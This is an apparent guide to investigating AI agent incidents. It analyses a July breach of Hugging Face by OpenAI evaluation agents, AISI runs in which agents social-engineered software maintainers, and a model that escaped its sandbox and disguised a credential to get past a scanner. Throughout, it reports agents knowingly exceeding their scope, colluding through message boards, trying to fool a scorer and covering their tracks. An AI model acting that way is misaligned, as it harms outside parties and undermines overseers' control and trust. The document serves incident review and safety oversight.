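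In the 10 selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. No human was there, so the harness sent its default reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The reply is a standard part of Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, and its developers presumably meant only to keep the agent working. A snapshot that recorded "standard harness" without the code or the text of the reply would omit a message that Astra sometimes took as approval.

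OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way, with Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or roughly one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

These results don't necessarily conflict. AISI chose situations in which an agent had run out of legitimate options and could see a way onto the internet. Astra could behave better than Sol in most work and worse when stuck on a hard cyber task. A reviewer should be wary of citing a model's general safety record as evidence about an incident, unless the tests behind that record used similar settings.

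### Why a rerun may not reproduce an incident

Even with a complete snapshot, investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident. OpenAI has locked away the July prototype and removed the package service that its agents used. Investigators can't responsibly restore a live route into another company's systems for a test, so they have to simulate part of the environment.

A simulation built from the design documents may also differ from the system the agents used. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's test of the simulated company network, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first compromising the outer machines. Rebuilding the network as designed would give the models a harder task, and they might fail it.

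The agent may also notice that it is in a simulation. Souly and colleagues found that Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying they might not be. It correctly spotted some errors in the simulation, but it also claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must be fake. The researchers think these suspicions may have contributed to some of the attacks, but note that they may also have been an excuse for an attack that had another cause. In other tests, an agent that suspects an evaluation might behave better than usual.

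Newer models may be more likely to recognize that they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Investigators who substitute a newer model for one they can no longer run may therefore get a response that is less natural, as well as different from the original model's.

Starting a rerun shortly before the decision being investigated is often more efficient. Investigators can take the original transcript up to that point, let the model continue from it many times, and then change one setting, such as the system prompt. AISI used compaction summaries as a similar shortcut. This method can show how a setting affects the next few steps, but not how often an agent would reach that point from the beginning.

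A laboratory can also search its stored runs, which record the original model under real conditions. Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search worked, but it could have missed incidents that left none of the signs it looked for.

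### How many reruns are enough

A rerun can fail to reproduce an incident by chance alone. If an agent crosses a boundary in a fraction $p$ of runs, the probability that it never does so in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, that probability must be at most 0.05, so $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. If the rate is 1%, investigators need 299 runs.

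| Rate per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance that 100 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 59 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 299 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |

This can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the simulated company network cost a median of $429 each, so 299 runs at that price would cost about $128,000.

If every run is clean, investigators can use the same formula to find the highest rate $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of $n$ clean runs, by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small rates, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so $p$ is about $3/n$. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After ten, it could be as high as about 26%, using the exact formula because the approximation is less accurate at higher rates.

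The same calculation applies to the 0% result for GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulation. Souly and colleagues tested that model on a smaller set of scenarios but expect the result to be indicative, which it may well be. However, if the set had contained 50 runs, for example, the upper bound would be about 6%, the same as the rate they measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's harness experiment would have needed many more runs. If 20% of agents attacked infrastructure at baseline, OpenAI would have needed about 1,500 runs without a single attack to show with 95% confidence that the production setup had cut the rate to 0.2%. Showing the same hundredfold reduction from a baseline of 2% would have taken about 15,000. OpenAI has the means to run that many, but readers can't tell whether it did.

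### When agents influence each other

These calculations assume that runs are independent, meaning one agent's behavior doesn't affect another's. That assumption clearly failed for the July agents. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators who worked on the METR report, the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours and then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. METR counts about 700 agents in the attack, but many of them joined a project that others had started, so the count doesn't represent 700 separate decisions to begin an attack.

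Tests of single agents can be far too reassuring. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a message board by itself, and most agents that found a board would join. In 299 isolated runs, investigators would have only a 26% chance of seeing any agent start a board, and they could never see another agent join. In a shared environment with 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts a board is 70%, and hundreds might join. Even a very large number of isolated runs can't set an upper limit on the rate of this behavior in a shared environment, because they measure a different situation.

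Interaction between agents also reduces how much evidence a large number of runs provides. A standard approximation for grouped data treats $n$ runs in groups of $m$ agents as equivalent to about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent runs, where $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, if 1,000 clean runs come from 20 environments with 50 agents each and $\rho$ is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 93 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If all the agents in an environment always behave alike, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to only 20.

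AISI's 122 runs had a milder form of the same problem, since some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. The snapshot should therefore record each run's start and end times and the services it shared with other runs. A reviewer can then report the number of separate environments as well as the number of agents.

To reproduce an incident like July's properly, investigators would have to repeat the whole environment, with 1,200 agents each time. They would need 59 repeats, or about 70,000 agent runs, for a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs in one environment in 20, and more for rarer events. Few laboratories would pay for that, but rerunning a single agent to see what it does next is more practical. The original transcripts will usually remain the best evidence of how the agents influenced each other.

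## Task instructions and rules in force

A configuration snapshot preserves the system prompt, but an agent can also receive rules from the task description, from files that come with the task and from automatic replies in the harness. Staff have their own rules, which the agent usually never sees, such as who may approve a run and when someone has to stop it. A review needs both sets because either the agent or the staff can break their rules while the other follows theirs. For example, an agent can obey every instruction in a run that staff should have stopped.

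### Rules for agents and rules for staff

| Rules for | Subject | Question the rule should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Task | What counts as success? |
| Agent | Scope | Which systems may the agent use, and which may it attack? |
| Agent | Forbidden actions | What may it not do, even if that would complete the task? |
| Agent | Reality of targets | Are the people and systems it meets real or simulated? |
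| Agent | Priority | Which instruction wins if two conflict? |
| Agent | Stopping and asking | How can it report a broken task, ask for permission or give up? |
| Staff | Approval | Who may start a run with this model and this access? |
| Staff | Monitoring | Who watches the run, and which alerts must they act on? |
| Staff | Halting | When must someone pause the run, and who can order it? |
| Staff | Notification | Whom must staff tell, inside and outside the laboratory, and how soon? |
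| Staff | Restarting | Who may approve it, and on what evidence? |

The review should quote the task instructions and rules, because a summary can omit important details. METR reports that the July agents' instructions limited them to one specified vulnerability in the target and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. An outsider can tell from that summary that a rule against cheating existed, but not whether the prompt mentioned the internet or other companies' systems.

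The review should quote the versions of the task instructions and rules that were in force on the day of the incident. In its August report, OpenAI describes escalation rules that it was still developing, which a hurried reader could mistake for rules that staff had ignored in July. Laboratories often rewrite their policies soon after an incident, so it is safest to save a dated copy with each run. If staff were following an unwritten custom, the review should describe it and name the people who confirmed it.

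Each exception to a rule should have its own entry that identifies who granted it, which runs it covered and what would end it, such as the arrival of a more capable model. The unsanctioned actions at the UK's AISI happened in a cyber range, a simulated network in which agents practise attacks. AISI's cyber ranges had open internet access, an exception to the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

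### Four ways a rule can fail

Once the reviewer has the text, the next step is to work out why the rules did not prevent the incident. The four main possible reasons call for different fixes.

| Failure | Evidence for it | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| No rule existed | Nothing in the quoted texts covers the action | Write a rule, and look for other things its authors took for granted |
| The rule was ambiguous | Careful readers disagree about what it required, or two instructions conflict | Reword it, or state which instruction has priority |
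| The agent recognised the rule and broke it | The agent mentioned the rule, or worked around a control that it knew enforced the rule | Change the training, monitoring or technical limits |
| The rule was impossible to follow | No permitted method completes the task | Repair or remove the task, or let the agent report the problem |

An agent can always obey a rule by giving up on the task, so calling a rule "impossible to follow" means that the agent could not both obey it and complete the task. The reviewer should check whether the instructions allowed the agent to give up and how the scorer treated agents that did.

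The reviewer also has to check whether the rule was still in context when the agent acted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. If a compaction summary had dropped the rule, the agent was effectively working without it. If the rule was present but the agent gave it too little weight, better summaries would not help.

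### Impossible tasks in ExploitGym

Many of the July agents probably could not follow the rule about the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

These percentages understate the difference, because the never-solved group is much smaller than the rest of the benchmark. Suppose the agents discussed $D$ tasks. Then $0.93D$ of them came from the 198 never-solved tasks and $0.07D$ from the other 700. The ratio of the two rates is

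$$\frac{0.93D/198}{0.07D/700} \approx 47.$$

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI rounded the 93%, so the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, because 93% of the total cannot exceed the 198 never-solved tasks. In that case, at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks came up.

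The ratio reflects more than the effect of impossibility. An agent that solves its task stops running, while a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to find the board and more reason to ask for help. Some of the 198 tasks may also be possible but very hard. Even so, a ratio this large is strong evidence that the agents using the board were mainly those that could not make progress, and it gives a reviewer a short list of tasks to inspect first.

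The number of impossible tasks may also be higher than 198. METR cites an ExploitGym estimate that the specified vulnerability cannot be exploited in roughly 30–40% of the target programs, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks if each task counts once. One possible explanation for the gap is that some tasks counted as solved were impossible by the permitted method. To pass, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data it was supposed to obtain by breaking into the target. OpenAI's setup checked the flag but not how the agent had obtained it. The ExploitGym estimate could also be too high.

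For each task in an incident, the review should record whether anyone had solved it by the permitted method, whether its authors had doubts about it, and what staff knew when they launched the run. OpenAI says that it tries to fix faulty training tasks but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

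Deleting every task that no model has solved would be a mistake in a capability evaluation, since those tasks may be the only ones that distinguish a new model from its predecessors. A laboratory could instead run them separately, under tighter containment, and let agents report a task as impossible. Some agents might use that option to avoid hard work, and staff could estimate how often by including tasks they know are solvable.

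### What the July agents recognised

Impossible tasks explain why agents looked for other methods, but not why they attacked another company. To check whether the agents had misunderstood their instructions, the METR and Redwood investigators ran AI classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. METR reports strong evidence that agents often described their own or other agents' behavior as unintended. The investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

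One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A reviewer should record both that this agent could not complete the task within the rule and that it knowingly broke the rule. Fixing the task would remove the first problem, but the model might still break rules when it gets stuck for some other reason. The samples are too small to estimate what share of the 700 attacking agents recognised the limit, but they make it unlikely that the agents generally misunderstood it.

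A few agents held back. One judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, although it kept using other stolen access. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the message board for consent and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. These agents could limit specific actions, but METR found that ethical concerns only rarely restricted what they did.

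The instructions may also have given the agent no usable way to ask for help. Among the handful of agents that considered alerting a human, one noted that there was no user to notify, another concluded that it could not report the problem externally, and a third thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. None of them looked for a way to report. The review should record whether the harness offered any channel to a human and whether the prompt mentioned it, because ignoring an available channel is a different problem from not having one.

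Reviewers should also compare the enforcement described in the instructions with the enforcement that existed. The July agents took the warning about other approaches seriously and spent days trying to deceive a transcript check that did not exist. According to METR, they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Telling the agents that there was no check would have been a poor remedy, because they could then have cheated at once and made the evaluation worthless. A real check would have made the warning true, though the agents might still have tried to defeat it.

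### The GitHub post

In its July 20 post on long-horizon models, OpenAI describes an agent that had two conflicting instructions. The company was testing an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging. Under the contest's instructions, however, participants submit results to a public GitHub repository as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review.

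The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and opened a pull request. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the model's method, and six later record submissions cited it.

The two documents gave different destinations, but the word "only" in OpenAI's instruction ruled out GitHub, and an instruction from the person running the agent should normally take priority over a contest's general guidance. The sandbox was another sign that the model was not supposed to post there. An agent that had merely confused the two destinations would probably have stopped or asked when it was blocked, so a knowing breach is more likely. However, OpenAI does not quote the model's reasoning about the conflict, and the model might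 have lost track of the Slack instruction, given what OpenAI found about memory in long runs. The best evidence would be the reasoning trace from just before the model started looking for a vulnerability.

In a second, less ambiguous example from the same OpenAI post, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation's servers. After a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was the purpose. OpenAI does not mention a written instruction against taking the solutions. But the model's statements show that it evaded a control knowingly, so a reviewer can record deliberate evasion without showing that the prompt forbade the wider plan.

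OpenAI concludes that approving actions one at a time is not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. Instructions that only ban particular commands can have the same weakness, since an agent can reach the forbidden result another way. The prompt should therefore also name the results to avoid, such as publishing anything outside the company.

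### AISI's 122 runs

The agents in AISI's evaluation had fewer explicit limits. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges and asked them to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they should not count as 19 separate decisions to break a rule.

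In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

AISI gave its agents internet access for downloading tools but did not specifically instruct them to avoid other uses of it or to avoid social engineering. Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' legal news service, quotes AISI's technical report as saying the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. This assumption was reasonable while models rarely did such things, but it meant that AISI omitted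 a rule that would have been easy to write.

The agents in these runs could break a rule without violating an explicit ban in the prompt. AISI also refers to an "intended task scope", which a prompt can define without listing every forbidden use of the internet. If the prompt limited the agents to the simulated network, attacking a real software project broke that limit even though there was no explicit ban on social engineering. The agents were also subject to rules that AISI had not written, including GitHub's terms of service. GitHub confirmed that some of their actions violated those terms, so GitHub had not authorised those actions, whatever the prompt contained.

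In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. But AISI saw unsanctioned behavior even in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompts cannot explain all of it. The review has to pair each of the 10 runs with the exact prompt its agent received, because a single finding for the whole evaluation would hide this difference.

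It is also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real. Shepparton News describes the challenge as a fictional cybersecurity scenario, but the agents had a working connection to real websites. AISI reports mixed evidence on when the agents understood that their actions had real-world effects. If the prompt presented everything as fiction, an agent could have misjudged what it was doing without misreading any rule. A clear instruction would identify the simulated systems and tell the agent to treat everything else as real.

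### What staff had to do

Reviewers can apply the same four categories to rules for staff. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so an engineer with separate procedures for each may not know which to follow when agents start leaving each other notes. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must respond to misaligned behavior and who can decide to pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. A reviewer should find out who held each of these powers at the time of the incident and whether the staff on duty knew who did.

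Even a clear rule for halting a run needs to specify which alerts it covers. OpenAI's new rule is to pause a run unless staff can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. This would catch an alert that is correct but seems harmless, like the one in June after which staff let the evaluation continue. However, OpenAI describes the rule in connection with monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. The written policy should specify whether the rule covers both.

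Staff also need the means to follow a rule. OpenAI is building shutdown tools meant to let responders find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. Until such tools exist, responders may be unable to stop every run of an evaluation quickly when ordered to, and a reviewer who blamed them for the delay would miss the cause. AISI staff ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. The weakness before the alert was that AISI relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

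After the GitHub case and similar failures, OpenAI paused internal use of the long-horizon model and added a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false. This is convenient for minor alerts, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the work finished. For a suspected breach of a security boundary, a second person should have to approve resuming the work, and the log should record both names.

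### Why record rules that agents may ignore

Written rules are weak controls. The July agents discussed their rule at length and broke it, and the model in the speedrun got past both an explicit instruction and a sandbox. AISI rightly argues that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. This might suggest that reviewers should concentrate on firewalls and credentials and spend little time on the prompt.

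The reviewer needs the rules to judge whether the agent's conduct was unauthorised. Opening a pull request is the normal way to enter the NanoGPT speedrun, and a network log would not distinguish OpenAI's model from any other participant. The model's pull request was unauthorised because OpenAI had told it to use only Slack and had blocked outside access. Without a record of those limits, a reviewer might report the incident as a successful contest entry.

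OpenAI's preliminary experiment with its production prompt and harness suggests that prompts can influence behavior, although it did not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. An instruction alone is not sufficient protection, so the review should list next to each rule the technical control that backed it up and how that control performed. For the GitHub post, the entry would pair the instruction to use only Slack with the sandbox, which the model escaped after an hour.

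## Timeline, causes and corrective actions

A laboratory's saved rules, settings and permissions each describe its systems at one moment. To explain an incident, a reviewer has to put these records in order and add what people noticed and decided in between.

### Building one timeline

Agent actions, alerts, human decisions and configuration changes belong on one timeline. A laboratory usually records them in different places, such as transcripts, a security tool, staff messages and a deployment log. If each team keeps its own list, a reviewer can easily miss that staff restarted an evaluation a day after a repair.

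Each entry should give the time an event happened and the time someone learned of it, because people often learn of events long afterward. Agents wrote their first unexpected file to OpenAI's package service on April 20, but nothing in the company's report suggests that anyone noticed it that spring. The entry should also identify the team that learned of the event, whom it told, and which records the times come from.

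OpenAI's technical report ends with a table of nearly 70 key technical events. All 18 entries before July 5 describe actions by agents. The table omits a staff observation on May 26, the alert on June 27 and the restart on July 7, which appear only in the body of the report. OpenAI did call the events "technical", but a reader who relied only on the table would miss most of the occasions when someone could have intervened.

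The choice of start date also affects how long the delay appears. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dated the start of the incident to July 9 and noted that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Counted from the May 26 observation, the delay was 55 days. METR's investigation covered June 26 onwards because OpenAI chose to start from the day an agent first gained administrator access to the package service. It is safer to start with the earliest event that involved the same behavior or component, and to move the date back if an earlier one is found.

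The reviewer has to group the agent's actions in the timeline and link each group to the raw logs, because there can be too many to list individually. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder, an average of one every 12 seconds.

### From April 20 to July 20

The table combines OpenAI's list of events with the human decisions in the rest of its report.

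| Time (UTC) | Event | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| April 20, 07:59 | Agents write an unexpected file to the package service | No sign that anyone noticed |
| May 12, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first request for other agents | No sign that anyone noticed |
| May 26, 18:24 | Agents reach an outside address through the service | Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and some disallowed internet access |
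| June 26, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the service | No sign that anyone noticed until July 5 |
| June 27 | A security tool detects network scanning | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after an outage | They find the administrator-level compromise |
| July 6, 01:16 | The rebuilt service comes online | Leaders of incident response are unaware of the message board |
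| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI doesn't say who approved this |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | No alert reported |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to an agent | No alert reported |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server | No alert reported |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about the breach made public the day before | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
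| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Responders later link it to ExploitGym and start stopping runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

### What the warnings could have shown

Hindsight makes a warning look clearer than it was, because the reader already knows which of many odd events mattered. For each warning, a reviewer should record what information people had at the time and then ask what modest step it would have justified.

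On May 26, the internal team could see that an agent was communicating through shared software and that some agents had internet access they shouldn't have had. The team could have asked which other runs used the same software and alerted the people responsible for incident response, even though it could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told.

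By June 27, the responders had found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. Their advice to let the run continue is easier to understand because ExploitGym tests hacking, so scanning may have looked like normal behavior in the wrong place. But once they knew that agents were working through the service, checking it for new accounts would have been an ordinary precaution. Agents had created two administrator accounts there on the evening of June 26, at 20:28 and 20:37. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorized account only on July 5.

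By July 5, OpenAI had evidence of a serious compromise by its own agents. It repaired the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, as a security team normally would. The repair did not address why the agents had attacked the service or whether they would do it again. People could have asked both questions before the July 7 restart without knowing anything about Hugging Face.

The leaders responsible for detection and response may not have asked because they did not know about the message board. OpenAI writes that its existence was "not apparent" to them in early July, although an internal team had seen it in May and on-call responders had described it in June. The timeline therefore points to a failure to pass information on, which better monitoring alone would not fix.

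On July 17, OpenAI had one more chance to find out whether its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had just announced an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that its own agents had taken over the package service. The announcement alone was weak evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because many other organisations ran agents. But anyone who also knew about the July 5 compromise had good reason to check OpenAI's outgoing traffic.

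A laboratory can test for hindsight bias by showing the June 27 alert to engineers from outside the team, mixed with similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, and asking which runs they would stop. If most would have let the ExploitGym run continue, the laboratory should examine its rules and training before the individuals involved. The review should also state how many similar alerts the on-call staff received that month, because a single scanning alert in June would have deserved more attention than the fiftieth. OpenAI doesn't publish that number.

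An organisation can act on a warning before harm occurs. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys for running public models in March, and that attackers probed its public systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR treated both events as near misses and increased its spending on security. However, outside attackers are easier to recognise as a threat than an organisation's own evaluation.

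### One root cause or several

In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity expert Junade Ali explained the incident by saying that an offensive agent "was given indirect access to the internet". The agents could not have reached Hugging Face without that access, but it doesn't explain why they tried to, or why they were still running after June 27.

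Reviewers looking for the root cause tend to stop at whatever is easiest to fix. They also confuse whether this breach would have happened without a given factor with whether something similar would have. Without an internet route, the breach of Hugging Face would not have happened, but agents would probably still have cheated and attacked internal services, as some had already done in training. Reviewers should answer both questions for every factor they list.

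OpenAI attributes the behavior to impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages between agents, and adds that training had reinforced some of the conduct. The evidence for these four factors is uneven.

| Factor | What OpenAI or METR measured | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Never-solved tasks dominated the discussion on the message board | That agents with solvable tasks would not have started a board |
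| Persistence | Agents with more reasoning effort joined the board more often | That the trained trait mattered, as well as the extra time |
| Messages between agents | Over 90% of 533 established board users quickly joined the attack | What those agents would have done without the board |
| Training | Out-of-bounds probing and serious unauthorised communication rose during a training run | That this rise caused the behavior in July |

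OpenAI blames the persistence that it trained into the prototype, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the company's chart compares levels of reasoning effort, which is a setting rather than a trained trait. To measure the trait, OpenAI would have to compare the prototype with a less persistent model on the same tasks and with the same budget.

The evidence about messages is better, because METR could follow them from agent to agent. After one agent posted a working copy of the first technique against Hugging Face, hundreds of agents switched to the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% is a lot of influence for one agent. However, METR's transcripts came only from agents that had used the board or shown signs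 of the intrusion, so they include no proper comparison group.

OpenAI writes that messages caused the models "to deviate from their goal". METR's account suggests a narrower effect, because many agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. The messages probably redirected their cheating more often than they started it. If so, blocking communication would have made the attack smaller and less capable, but many agents would still have misbehaved on their own.

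OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is hard to accept because the company had trained the prototype to be persistent, impossible tasks had turned up in training by May, and agents had been leaving each other messages since that month. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had a general tendency to improvise message boards. All three conditions had been present for weeks, so they were likely to occur together eventually.

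METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The incidents included sandbox escapes, fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. The 44 cases can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many incidents went unnoticed. But they show that agents had escaped sandboxes before, so OpenAI as a company had reason to take the possibility seriously in June, whether or not its on-call staff had read the report.

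### How training may have contributed

Agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by exploiting their environment. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning to measure how such behavior changed during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Agents probed infrastructure more as the run progressed. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly flat, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

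OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of legitimate training. It had taught models to cooperate through an official tool, and they apparently carried the habit into settings where the tool was unavailable. Agents would write notes to themselves in shared software, others would find the notes and infer that other agents were present, and some of the resulting cooperation earned rewards. The prototype was also in training while the first message board and the unintended internet route were available. The model may therefore have learned from an unfixed flaw in the environment, which is a strong reason to fix such flaws during training even if they cause no immediate damage.

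The reviews are good evidence that the behavior became more common, but they don't fully establish why. Models become more capable during training, so a later version might find more flaws without being more inclined to look for them. OpenAI could separate capability from inclination by counting failed attempts as well as successes. It could also run saved versions from different points in training through the same simulated tasks. If later versions tried to break out more often, even when the tools and instructions made breaking out equally easy for every version, that would support OpenAI's explanation.

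Nobody outside the company has published a check of this account, since METR's agreement excluded the question of how training produced the behavior. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, writes in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that media reports suggest someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. This evidence is second-hand, and a vague warning would prove little. A reviewer should find the original message, its date and its recipients, and add them to the timeline.

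### The questions METR wants answered

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. On July 28 it published the questions such an investigation should answer. Its own work on the July attack covered only some of them.

| Question | Did METR investigate it for the July attack? |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and in what setting? | Yes |
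| What instructions did the agents have? | Yes |
| What did they do, and how did their reasoning change? | Yes |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes |
| Did separate agents collaborate? | Yes |
| Was the behavior part of a broader pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances? | No |
| How did training produce the behavior, and how could the developer address it? | No |

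At OpenAI's request, METR also examined whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. This was worthwhile because the impossible tasks turned out to matter a great deal.

The three omitted questions are the most important for a laboratory to answer before it trains its next model, and they require the most access to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but it had six days at OpenAI, where it spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

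### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test assesses whether the outcome would have been different if one condition had changed and the others had stayed the same. Some of these tests need only the timeline. If staff had stopped ExploitGym on June 27, that would probably have prevented the July 4 outage. It would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the runs that carried it out started on or after July 7 and the prototype had already learned its habits. Stopping ExploitGym would have helped mainly if it had led someone to investigate. Keeping the evaluation closed on July 7 would have prevented the July 11 breach almost by definition, though the same model might have done something similar later.

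Claims about a model's motive need experiments to support them. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on whether concerning behavior reflects bad intent, proposes reading the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then changing the environment to test them. The researchers built six environments for practicing this method. Since nobody can directly observe the true reason for a model's action, they rely on several independent experiments reaching the same answer.

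The method could help settle whether the agents in the July incident were mainly looking for solutions or for information about the scorer. Investigators could put both within reach in a simulation and record which the agent opens first. In a second set of runs, they could include the scorer's code in the task description. If agents still looked for solutions, a search for information about the scorer could not fully explain their behavior. The prototype is unavailable, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and would be a reasonable substitute, provided the review discloses the substitution.

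A related post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, cautions that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, because closer study of concerning behavior has mostly found benign explanations. A confused agent can send the same command as a defiant one. In the July case, the agents said they were out of scope, which makes simple confusion unlikely but doesn't show what else the model would be willing to do.

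### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI's whole plan depends on its estimate that current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company says the monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity".

Whether the claim of "more than a day" holds depends on which event counts as the breach. If it was the first disclosure of internal data, at 04:38 on July 11, the page had to arrive by 04:38 on July 10. That was five hours before an agent shared the Hugging Face tokens it had found, so the monitor must have reacted to something earlier, such as the internet access or the new message board on July 8. If the breach was the first command on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07, the token discovery could have triggered the page in time. The first disclosure came more than three days after the first internet access, so "more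 than a day" may be a cautious estimate, or the monitor may have missed the earliest signs.

OpenAI could check the claim by replaying the transcripts through the monitor. It would fix the monitor's version and alert thresholds, then feed in the transcripts in the order the agents produced them, with no access to later text. The replay should include every run from those days, because testing only on runs with known attacks can't reveal false alarms. OpenAI would then publish the time of the first alert and the action that triggered it. It would have to add the notification delay, which it aims to keep within 30 minutes, and confirm that the alert was severe enough to wake someone. METR's approximate timestamps should be precise enough for a claimed margin of a day.

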